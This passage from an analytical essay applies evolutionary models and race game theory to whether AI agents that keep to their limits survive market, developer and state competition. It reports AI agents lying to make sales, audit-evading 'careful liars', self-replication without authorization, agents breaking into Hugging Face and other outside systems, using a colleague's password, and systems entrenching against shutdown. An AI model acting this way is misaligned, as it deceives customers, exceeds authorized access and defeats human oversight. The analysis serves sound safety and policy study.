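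The comparisons with chess programs and dogs are both imperfect. A chess program can only choose moves, so its record is weak evidence about agents that hold passwords and send emails. People selected dogs for docility itself, which clearly affects control. In terms of the Price equation, the disagreement is about the covariance between capability and constraint. Buyers who care only about capability will spread weaker limits if more capable agents tend to have them, but will spread constraint if more capable agents keep to their limits better. Boudry cites a post in which Will Rinehart says that newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. That suggests a positive relationship so far, but developers produce much of the improvement by retraining, which belongs in the equation's transmission term.

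Müller and colleagues also object, in a passage Boudry quotes, that domestication presumes central control. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors then decide which versions spread. A developer may select for docility while a downstream platform selects for attention or for evading filters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders. He thinks that having many breeders with different tastes makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one type.

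That works for dogs, since shepherds and hunters wanted different animals. Merchants in one market have more similar aims, because nearly all of them want sales. Boudry accepts that people may breed AI systems for harmful purposes, and compares this to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. He attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. But an honest agent can lose its customers to a misleading one whichever of these is the cause.

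Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its "phenotype", its outward behavior, and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks will show no such failure about 90% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that breeders see only outward behavior but notes that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. Their ignorance mattered less because a bad temper shows often and one dog can harm only a limited number of people. A software agent with a rare fault may already be running in a million copies when the fault first appears.

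They also disagree about deception. Boudry defines it as spreading false information to benefit one's own survival or reproduction. He argues that language models only appear to deceive, because the future spread of a deployed model doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. But it does depend on this when merchants keep or drop an agent according to its sales, or when a developer trains the next version of a model on conversations that ended in a sale. In both cases, a false statement that helps make a sale makes similar statements more common later. This is the feedback that Boudry's definition requires, though it need not give the agent any wish to survive.

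The two sides disagree less about the ecosystem scenario than they seem to. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in computers to copy themselves without authorization. They conclude that governments should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that such caution has its own downsides, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects some to escape eventually, and compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never ended in catastrophe.

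Control of reproduction is only one kind of control, however. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face went far beyond any reasonable scope, but OpenAI still decided which models to train next, so by Boudry's definition they remained domesticated. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model, for its capacity to evolve.

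### A merchant who sees only sales

Dog breeding rewards docility because owners can usually tell which dogs bite, and they or their neighbors are the ones who get bitten. The whole dispute depends on whether buyers of AI agents are in a similar position.

Suppose a merchant earns $10 on each pair of headphones, and each agent deals with 1,000 customers a month. A constrained agent makes 200 sales. An unconstrained agent makes 220, because it tells some customers that the headphones are waterproof and 20 of them buy for that reason. A merchant who compares sales will prefer the unconstrained agent, which brings in $2,200 instead of $2,000.

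If half of the 20 misled customers return their headphones, and each return costs the merchant $30, including the lost profit on the sale, the unconstrained agent's profit falls from $2,200 to $1,900. A merchant who compares profit after returns will then choose the constrained agent. The merchant does not need to read conversations or catch an agent lying, because profit after returns already includes the cost of the lies.

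In general, if m is the profit on a sale, r the chance that a misled customer returns the product, and L the cost of a return, lying pays the merchant when

**m > rL**

Here m is $10 and L is $30, so lying is profitable if fewer than a third of misled customers return their headphones. The next table varies the arrangement. In its row on pooled returns, the merchant runs five agents of each kind and divides the total cost of returns equally among all ten.

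| What the merchant compares | Constrained agent | Unconstrained agent | Agent that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sales | 200 | 220 | Unconstrained |
| Profit, if half of misled customers return the product | $2,000 | $1,900 | Constrained |
| Profit, if a fifth of them do | $2,000 | $2,080 | Unconstrained |
| Profit, if half do but the merchant pools the cost | $1,850 | $2,050 | Unconstrained |
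| Profit, if half do but the platform pays for returns | $2,000 | $2,200 | Unconstrained |
| Profit without returns, if a trusted honesty rating brings constrained agents 15% more customers | $2,300 | $2,200 | Constrained |

With pooled returns, the merchant bears the whole cost of the lies but cannot trace it to particular agents, so the unconstrained agents look better even though the firm would earn more without them. When the platform pays for returns, the merchant has no financial reason to replace lying agents, even if it reads every conversation and knows exactly which ones lie. To have that reason, the merchant must both pay for the returns and know, from its accounts or otherwise, which agents caused them. Delay can have the same effect as pooling. If returns arrive after six weeks and merchants choose their agents after four, they choose on sales alone.

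The honesty rating works differently, because customers choose which agent to use. A constrained agent can make up for its lower rate of sales if the rating brings it just 10% more customers. But the rating has to be hard to fake, since an unconstrained agent would gain even more from it.

Similar problems arise with other limits. An agent might use a colleague's password to finish a task on time. Its user sees the result but not the method, and any harm may fall on the colleague. Users learn even less from ordinary use about whether an agent accepts shutdown. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and one so closely tied to daily operations that removing it would disrupt them. The second is more likely to survive. Its owner is worse off for being unable to remove it, but discovers this only after coming to depend on it.

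Selection on sales can also be slow and noisy. If merchants give each kind of agent work in proportion to its sales, the ratio of unconstrained to constrained agents grows by a factor of 1.1 each month. At that rate, unconstrained agents would take about 46 months to go from 10% of the market to 90%. A merchant who compares one agent of each kind would see the unconstrained one make more sales in about 86% of months. With only 100 customers per agent, that would fall to about 60% of months, which a small merchant could easily mistake for chance.

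### Audits and evasion

Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose the platform in the example removes a share of unconstrained agents each month. Removing more than about 9% eliminates their advantage of 1.1, and removing 20% reduces their numbers relative to constrained agents by 12% a month.

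A more careful kind of unconstrained agent might lie only when it is unlikely to be found out. It would make 210 sales instead of 220, and the platform would remove just 1% of these agents a month. Their numbers relative to constrained agents would grow each month by a factor of 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, while the reckless liars died out. Starting from one careful liar for every 99 constrained agents, the two kinds would be equally common after about ten years. If each round of selection lasted a week instead of a month, this would take a little over two years.

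Resistance therefore evolves in this example, as the biologists predict. But an imperfect audit could stop it, because the careful liars would also decline if the platform removed more than 4.8% of them each month. Boudry's expectation of a continuing arms race could therefore still hold, although a developer could produce a careful liar in a single step by retraining an agent, without waiting for the behavior to spread from a few agents.

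### Training models on what wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou had language models compete for three kinds of simulated audience. The models sold products, wrote election messages for voters and wrote posts for social media users. El and Zou then trained them to do better with each audience. The abstract gives these relative changes.

| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
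| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Winning attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

Harmful content increased even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful and keep to the facts they were given. A merchant who reads such an instruction in an agent's prompt might reasonably conclude that the agent is constrained. But after training on what wins, the agent can follow the instruction less often even though it remains in the prompt.

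These percentages are relative to the starting rates, so the changes may be smaller than they look. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but the practical importance of that increase also depends on how much disinformation there was to begin with.

If a single round of selection among pitches produced the whole increase in deceptive sales pitches, and the model copied the winners exactly, a deceptive pitch would need to be about 14% more likely to win than an honest one. If that advantage stayed the same in every later round, deceptive pitches would be in the majority after 28 rounds. This calculation is only an illustration, since training changes a model in many ways at once.

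The experiment's main limitation as evidence about markets is its simulated audiences. A simulated buyer reads two pitches and picks one but never receives the headphones, so it can't discover that they fail in the rain, return them or warn anyone else. The same was true of the human participants who compared the pitches. In the terms of the merchant example, El and Zou tested a market in which r is zero. The increase in deception is therefore evidence about selection when lying has no later penalty. Among real sellers with frequent returns or regular customers, deception could increase less or even decline.

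This limit matters less for politics and social media, where the simulated audience leaves out less of what would discourage deception in real life. A voter who believes a false message bears only a tiny part of the harm from electing the wrong candidate, and may never learn that the message was false. Someone who shares an invented story has already given the poster the attention they were competing for.

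### When constraint loses, wins or makes no difference

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of whether the chooser must bear the costs of an agent's errors. Accuracy rose when the market fined wrong answers and fell when it charged for output instead. In both versions, copying depended on profits alone, so nobody had to judge how careful an agent was. The fine was enough to improve accuracy because it made wrong answers reduce an agent's profits. However, arithmetic errors are easy to detect automatically, while detecting a misleading description of headphones may require a person to examine the product.

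Constrained agents are likely to lose business where breaking a limit raises the figure that buyers compare, and the resulting losses fall on others, arrive late or are pooled so that no one can trace them to an agent. This is often true of one-time sales to strangers and of competition for attention. Constrained agents are likely to gain business where buyers return often enough to find out whether they were told the truth, or where a merchant pays for each agent's mistakes and can tell which agent made them. Large companies that buy agents for their own use and keep detailed logs are more likely to meet these conditions than shoppers who deal with a seller's agent once.

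Sometimes the limit will have little effect on an agent's success, as in the bidding experiment of Ying, Dai and colleagues. In markets with few sales per agent, chance can also outweigh a small difference in success. In both cases, the share of constrained agents depends mainly on transmission, especially on how developers train their models and what operators write in the prompts.

A merchant pays for returns even if it cannot trace them to particular agents. In the example with pooled returns, a firm with ten constrained agents would earn $20,000 a month, while one with ten unconstrained agents would earn $19,000. Unconstrained agents would spread inside a firm that used both kinds, but firms that used only constrained agents would have more money to grow.

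## Competition between developers

In competition between developers, the group is a developer together with all the agents it has released. Developers have to consider time as well as the cost of misconduct, because training an agent to keep to its limits, and testing whether it does, delays its release while rivals sell theirs. Developers that skip these precautions have the advantage of releasing sooner, while those whose agents are reliable have the advantage of customers' trust.

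Delaying a release is expensive because models lose value quickly. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reports in its June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 6% a month. At that rate, a developer that holds back a finished model for three months of tests would have to sell it for about 16% less, unless customers paid a premium of about 20% for the testing. This estimate ignores the sales lost during those months and any fall in the cost of running the model.

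Over the same period, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. The OECD counts a developer as at the frontier if no other model offers better quality than its own for the same price. The number of developers at the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stay there for only a few months.

### Racing for a prize

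*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers who need W steps to reach a dominant position in a field of AI. At each step they share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer takes precautions, which cost c, and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs for one step in their simplest form. The table uses b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

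| Payoff per step | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

An unsafe developer does better whatever its rival does, and two unsafe developers also do better than two safe ones, so these payoffs alone give no reason to be safe. The conflict arises because the first developer to finish wins a prize B, which the two share if they finish together, but a developer that never takes precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

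If B is 10,000 and W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the market benefit of 4. The next table gives a developer's average payoff per step, including the prize and the risk.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

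At a risk of 60%, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both developers follow their own interest, each gets a payoff of 30.8, compared with 51 if both cooperated.

Ignoring the small terms b and c gives simple formulas for the range of risks in which this conflict arises. Two safe developers average B/2W per step. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast, so they average (1 − p)sB/2W. Both developers together therefore do better by being safe when p > 1 − 1/s.

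Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and imitate those with higher payoffs. The behavior more likely to take over is the one that earns more when half the rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer gets B/(2W) against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p)sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safe behavior is more likely to take over when its two payoffs add up to more than the two unsafe payoffs, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3s).

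Between these two limits, developers as a group do better if they are all safe, but imitation spreads unsafe conduct. With s = 1.5, this range runs from 33% to 78%. The range is wider when the speed advantage is smaller. It runs from 9% to 70% at s = 1.1, but only from 67% to 89% at s = 3. This is because two unsafe developers gain little from both moving 10% faster, but a single unsafe developer with a 10% advantage still takes the whole prize from a safe rival.

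In the upper part of the band, an industry that was already safe could stay safe. With s = 1.5 and a risk above about 67%, a lone unsafe developer does worse than the safe developers around it. Becoming safe is harder, because at a risk of 70%, safe developers do better than unsafe ones only when they make up more than 81% of the industry.

Adding developers to the race raises the band's upper limit, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. With five developers and s = 1.5, the limit is 94%. The same formula gives 97% for eight developers, the number the OECD counts at the frontier.

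In Traulsen and Nowak's model, by contrast, having more groups helped cooperators, because groups won by cooperating. Skipping precautions is what helps a group win in the race. Competition between developers therefore helps constrained agents only if constraint helps a developer win.

The lower limit of 33% depends on counting payoffs per step. The prize is the same for two safe developers as for two unsafe ones, but the unsafe pair reaches it after 67 steps instead of 100. Averaging per step makes sense if a new race begins as soon as one ends. If there is only one race and total payoffs matter, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above 1%, and the conflict extends from 1% to about 66%.

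The comparison also counts only the developers' own payoffs, not harm to customers and the public. An extended version, in which a disaster also reduces the safe rival's gains, has the same limits for this kind of race but still omits that harm. Including it would lower the risk at which safety becomes the better choice. Han and colleagues call the region below 33% the "innovation zone" and advise against restraining unsafe development there, but this advice holds only if outsiders suffer little.

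### When the finish is far away

In a long race, developers' earnings at each step matter more than the distant prize, and customers' reactions become important. In the full model, customers have some probability at each step of discovering that a developer is acting unsafely. If they do, they stop using its product for that step, and a safe rival gets the whole market.

Suppose unsafe conduct is discovered half the time. A safe developer then averages 1 per step against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer averages 1.2 against a safe rival and 1.5 against an unsafe one, before any losses from disaster. The safe developer's total is slightly higher (2.8 against 2.7), so safe conduct spreads even when there is no risk of disaster. This requires a probability of discovery of at least 49%.

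In the short race, being discovered hardly affects an unsafe developer's payoff. Against a safe rival, the developer averages 152.4 per step before accounting for the risk of disaster, and only 2.4 of that comes from current customers. Even if it lost all of them, it would still be far ahead from winning the prize.

It is unclear which race AI developers are in. The rapid turnover the OECD describes at the frontier suggests that no developer has yet gained a lasting advantage. But the OECD also warns that improving capabilities and partnerships with suppliers of chips and cloud services could give a few companies a definitive advantage. Developers that expect such an advantage have reason to behave as they would in the short race, even if they are wrong.

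### Sanctions, rewards and large competitors

In the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues also let safe developers slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, though doing so also slows them somewhat. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both developers, safe conduct can spread throughout the band. Safe developers that use the sanction still win prizes when they race each other, but an unsafe developer wins nothing when it races them.

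Weaker sanctions work in only part of the band. Powerful sanctions that place little burden on the sanctioner also suppress unsafe conduct when the risk is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. As with the innovation zone, they make this judgment without counting effects on the public.

A safe developer can instead help other safe developers by sharing knowledge or staff. If this adds 1 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the helper's, helpers prevail over unsafe developers when the risk is above 67%, compared with 78% for safe developers that don't help. Rewarding safe developers in this way does not cause over-regulation in the model. But helpers remain rare because, as with other forms of cooperation, a safe developer that accepts help and gives none does better than one that gives it.

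Differences in size between developers can also affect how safely they behave. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the race on networks in which each developer competes with and imitates only those it is linked to. Placing developers on a grid, each with four neighbors, made almost no difference to how often they behaved unsafely. Unsafe conduct became much less common when a few developers had very many links and most had few, as when a large company competes in dozens of markets and a start-up in one.

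Large competitors earn a payoff from every link, so their neighbors tend to copy them. This gives a large competitor a reason to be safe. With the simplified payoffs and a 50% risk, it averages 51 per link when it and its imitators are all safe, but 38.5 when they are all unsafe. In most simulations of long races, making the best-connected of 1,000 developers permanently safe was enough for the whole population to become safe.

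The effect nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links. The effect therefore requires developers to imitate whoever has the largest total profit, even if a smaller competitor earns more in each market. The eight leading developers are also far fewer than the 1,000 in the simulations. The best-connected companies in AI may be suppliers, since three cloud providers had 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD. A cloud provider that required precautions from its customers could influence many developers at once, but the simulations include only competitors.

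### People in the developers' place

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race and analyzed the choices of 338 participants. Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against one other participant. In every round, each chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, as in the model.

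Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The participant who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or 50 in a tie. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

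Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose safety more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected a participant's general appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development almost equally often at 60% and at 90%.

The way risk accumulated may explain this. A single unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose safety, and so to win the whole prize instead of half. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, that choice carried a risk of about 7% when the maximum risk was 60% and 10% when it was 90%. Participants who planned to make only one unsafe choice therefore faced much the same decision in both groups.

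Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% risk group later, and its results are hard to interpret. According to a figure caption, there was less unsafe play at 10% than at the higher risks, but the signs in the statistical tables indicate there was more, which is also what one would expect at a lower risk.

Their main conclusions come from exploratory analyses, which they chose after seeing that the predictions had failed. The strongest pattern is that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. In one regression, the odds were about 1.9 times as high. In the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the pattern may therefore reflect differences between reckless and cautious pairs rather than participants responding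 to each other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants chose safety in one round, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe development in the next, but this result was significant in only one of the two full regressions. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with those in the lead slightly more likely to make another.

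The rules also encouraged losing participants to choose unsafe development. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, so one who was certain to lose gained 1.4 points per round from unsafe development at no risk. A real developer that falls behind can still cause an accident. Finally, every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen unsafe development without one.

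If participants did respond to their rivals, the change was transmission, since nobody went out of business or copied a richer participant's strategy. In the race models, developers instead change by imitating successful ones, which takes time because someone has to succeed first. A developer that drops a precaution as soon as a rival does can change much faster.

### What trust is worth

Trust can outweigh speed only if customers can recognize safe developers and will pay more or wait longer for their products. The OECD expects worries about cybersecurity, safety and operational failures to increasingly hinder AI adoption, which suggests some demand for constrained agents. But it adds that these worries could raise the cost of switching suppliers and lead customers to buy AI bundled with security products from large integrated companies. In that case, customers would pay for safety without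 favoring the developers that do most to constrain their agents.

Customers also have more reason to pay for some limits than for others. A company that buys an agent benefits directly if the agent reports its mistakes truthfully and doesn't open files without permission. The company gains much less from the agent being honest with other people, and hardly anything from a developer's promise to stop training if a future model becomes too dangerous. Trust can therefore help select for limits that protect the buyer, while leaving limits that protect everyone else at a disadvantage.

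Revenue is a poor measure of the value of trust. Suppose a cautious developer and a less cautious rival each earn 100. The cautious developer earns 80 from coding agents and 20 from a chatbot, while its rival earns 20 from coding agents and 80 from a chatbot. The next year, coding revenue triples and chatbot revenue grows by half for every developer. The cautious developer now earns 270 and its rival 180, even though no customer chose either of them for its caution.

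A comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI would have the same problem, because the two companies do not sell the same mix of products to the same customers. Differences in the quality of their models would distort it further, since a developer can gain or lose the lead within months. Each developer's share of every part of the market would be useful to know, but the OECD describes data on market shares as difficult to obtain.

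A more convincing test would offer buyers the same model at the same speed, with and without an independent report on how reliably it stays within its limits, and vary the price. If buyers paid at least 20% more for the version with the report, trust could make up for a three-month delay at the recent rate of price decline. Researchers could also measure how customers' use of a developer's models changes after it weakens a public safety commitment, with similar customers of other developers as a control.

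### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Such a case arose at Anthropic in February 2026. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up.

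Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that pledge. It instead contains a safety roadmap, risk reports with provisions for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

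Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

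Anthropic's policy change was transmission rather than selection. It was probably not imitation either, since there is no sign that Anthropic copied the new rule from a more successful rival. Competition still mattered, because the company changed its policy in anticipation of how selection might affect it.

Such anticipation can work much faster than selection. Suppose one of eight equally large developers has pledged to pause, and the pledge makes it shrink by 10% a year relative to the others. Its share of the industry would take about seven years to halve, from 12.5% to 6.25%. If the developer drops the pledge, the share of the industry covered by the pledge falls to zero in a day.

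The executive's argument resembles a strategy in Han and colleagues' race model, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. In long races, the prospect of this response makes unsafe conduct less profitable and limits it to cases where the risk is lower. In short races it has no such effect, because the unsafe developer is already ahead by the time the safe one responds.

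Dropping the pledge could still leave a larger number of constrained agents in use than keeping it. Suppose a cautious developer accounts for 20% of AI agent use, and a pause would reduce this to 10%. If weaker rules allow it to keep the 20%, they provide more protection overall if they are more than half as effective as the old ones. This reasoning applies to everyday misconduct, where the harm depends on how many people use an agent, but not to the danger the pledge addressed, since a single model might cause a catastrophe whatever its developer's market share. The pledge also limited what Anthropic could train, and removing it did not by itself make the company's existing agents less honest or more likely to exceed their authorized scope.

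The change may have reduced trust in Anthropic. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited outsiders to hold it to account. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers regard the commitments as broken, and asks why any other company should make them if Anthropic can't. These reactions come from people who follow AI policy closely, and they do not show whether customers cared.

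What other companies do matters because Anthropic had hoped they would imitate it. On its policy page, Anthropic says that the governance of AI risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Rivals that could have copied the public pledge can just as easily copy its removal, which saves them money.

A joint pledge would avoid the disadvantage of pausing alone. In the race with a 60% risk of disaster, two developers that both take precautions average 51 per step, compared with 30.8 if neither does. But either could raise its own average to 61 by secretly breaking the agreement. The agreement will hold only if each developer expects its rival to detect a breach and the penalty is larger than the 10 it would gain. Developers can refuse to cooperate with a company that breaks the agreement, but they cannot fine it or halt its training.

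## Competition between states

In competition between states, each group consists of the agents under one state's laws. The European Union counts as a state here because its AI rules cover its whole market. A state can impose penalties that developers cannot impose on each other, and these can remove the advantage of unconstrained agents inside its borders. But it also competes with other states, and strict rules may drive away companies, slow its economic growth or weaken its military.

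### Regulation in the Price equation

Inside one state, the within-group term depends on the difference in fitness between constrained and unconstrained agents and on how mixed the population is. Fines and audits can reduce the difference in fitness. If unconstrained agents have an advantage of c, and audits catch a share a of them and lead to penalties that lower the fitness of those caught by f, the average advantage falls to c − af. Licensing can make the population less mixed. If a state admits only agents that pass a reliable test for constraints, nearly all of them are constrained, which leaves little variation for selection to act on.

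Suppose the earlier markets A and B are two states, and only A regulates. Constrained agents make up 80% of agents in A and 20% in B. Without regulation, an unconstrained agent has an advantage of 0.2 over a constrained one in either state.

| Rule in A | Between-group term | Within-group term | Constrained share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.072 | −0.032 | 52.7% |
| Expected penalty of 0.2 | +0.066 | −0.016 | 53.4% |
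| Expected penalty of 0.4 | +0.060 | 0 | 54.1% |
| Expected penalty of 0.4, and a compliance cost of 0.2 for every agent | +0.030 | 0 | 52.2% |

An expected penalty of 0.2 could mean that audits catch one unconstrained agent in four and penalize it by 0.8. This cancels the advantage of unconstrained agents in A, and a penalty of 0.4 gives constrained agents in A a large enough advantage to offset their disadvantage in B. The between-group term also shrinks, because punished agents leave fewer successors and A grows more slowly. In the last row, inspections and paperwork burden honest agents too, and the overall constrained share is lower than with no regulation.

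Under its rules, A's constrained share rises each round instead of falling. Once nearly all its agents are constrained, each has a fitness of 1.9 minus the compliance cost, while the fitness of agents in B approaches 1.1. A would therefore eventually outgrow B at any compliance cost below 0.8, as long as its government keeps the rules through the early rounds and its companies don't leave.

### What the EU has enforced

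The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that run most AI agents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If ignoring a rule saved it €30 million, it would profit on average only if its chance of receiving the maximum fine were below 5%.

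The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, which could help it learn of conduct that customers don't see, such as an agent exceeding its authorized scope inside a company.

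Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an October investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the rules. The investigation concerned agents that had hacked outside organizations. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic had searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in mid-October that the Commission had only asked for information and had not found a breach of the rules or imposed a sanction.

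The Commission may not have the power to impose a fine. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepts the exemption but says the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts reject that interpretation, a developer could be fined if its agent breaks its limits after release but not before, when developers are still learning what a new model can do.

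Enforcement of an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that fines may be slow. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports more than a dozen proceedings against large platforms since April 2023 and 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but fines on only three companies: €550 million for AliExpress, €200 million for Temu and €120 million for X. The Commission says that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services rather than fines. In support of this, it closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, made concessions. A similar concession by an AI developer would count as transmission.

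American states have smaller penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. A fine of that size can offset only a small advantage from breaking the law, so the law will have to work mainly through publicity.

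### When regulators do not regulate

In the table above, A is assumed to enforce its rules. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model enforcement as something that evolves too. Their model has three populations: users, who adopt AI or don't; developers, who comply with safety rules or don't; and regulators, who enforce the rules or cut corners. Members of each population imitate those who are doing better.

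Complying costs a developer c, while an unsafe developer pays a fine u if users adopt its product and the regulator enforces the rules. If x is the share of users who adopt AI and z the share of regulators who enforce, compliance pays when

**uxz > c**

In the numerical examples, the fine u is 1.5 and the cost of safety c is 0.5, so xz must exceed one third for developers to do better by complying. If 60% of users adopt AI and half the regulators enforce the rules, the expected fine is 0.45, which is less than the cost of safety, so developers do better by ignoring the rules. Adoption matters because a developer pays for safety whether or not anyone uses its product, but risks a fine only if someone does.

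In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, regardless of how well they regulate. Enforcement costs them money, and punishing a developer costs more, so a regulator who skimps on enforcement always does better. Enforcement eventually disappears and developers stop complying. Raising the fine makes no difference because no regulator imposes it. Users then adopt AI if even an unsafe product benefits them, and otherwise avoid it.

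Alalawi and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose the reward, after deducting the cost of punishment, is 1.5, enforcement costs 0.5, and everyone uses AI. Regulators then gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As developers become safe, regulators find fewer violations and stop enforcing. Unsafe developers then return, so enforcement and safety rise and fall in a cycle.

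The equations imply that larger fines don't raise average compliance over a full cycle, although the paper doesn't mention this. On average, a third of regulators enforce the rules and two thirds of developers comply. Doubling the fine halves average enforcement to one sixth but leaves average compliance at two thirds, because regulators enforce less as soon as the larger fine starts to work. Doubling the regulators' net reward raises average compliance to five sixths. To get more developers to constrain their agents, a government in this position should pay its inspectors more for finding violations rather than raise the fines.

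The second remedy relies on users who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that cuts corners loses its funding, which is 4 in the examples. If enforcement costs 0.5, regulators still do better by enforcing the rules when every developer complies, so the cycle stops. If it costs 5, regulators stop enforcing them, and careful users avoid even products that would have benefited them. The need for cheap enforcement is a serious condition for AI, since Alalawi and colleagues point out that evaluating advanced models takes expensive hardware and staff whom developers also want to hire.

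They wrongly claim that a state in which all users trust, all developers comply and no regulator enforces is stable under certain conditions. By their own equations, a developer that stopped complying in that state would save c and risk nothing.

The model fits private auditors, who compete for work and can copy each other's shortcuts, better than it fits the AI Office, which has no rival in the EU. It also assumes that users know how good each regulator is. *Trust or Check?* (2026) replaces the single decision to adopt with repeated dealings between users and a developer, and defines trust as checking the developer's product less often. Companies can shift growing risks onto users who have stopped checking. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to quantify what regulation would achieve, and that most models assume a winner-takes-all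 race.

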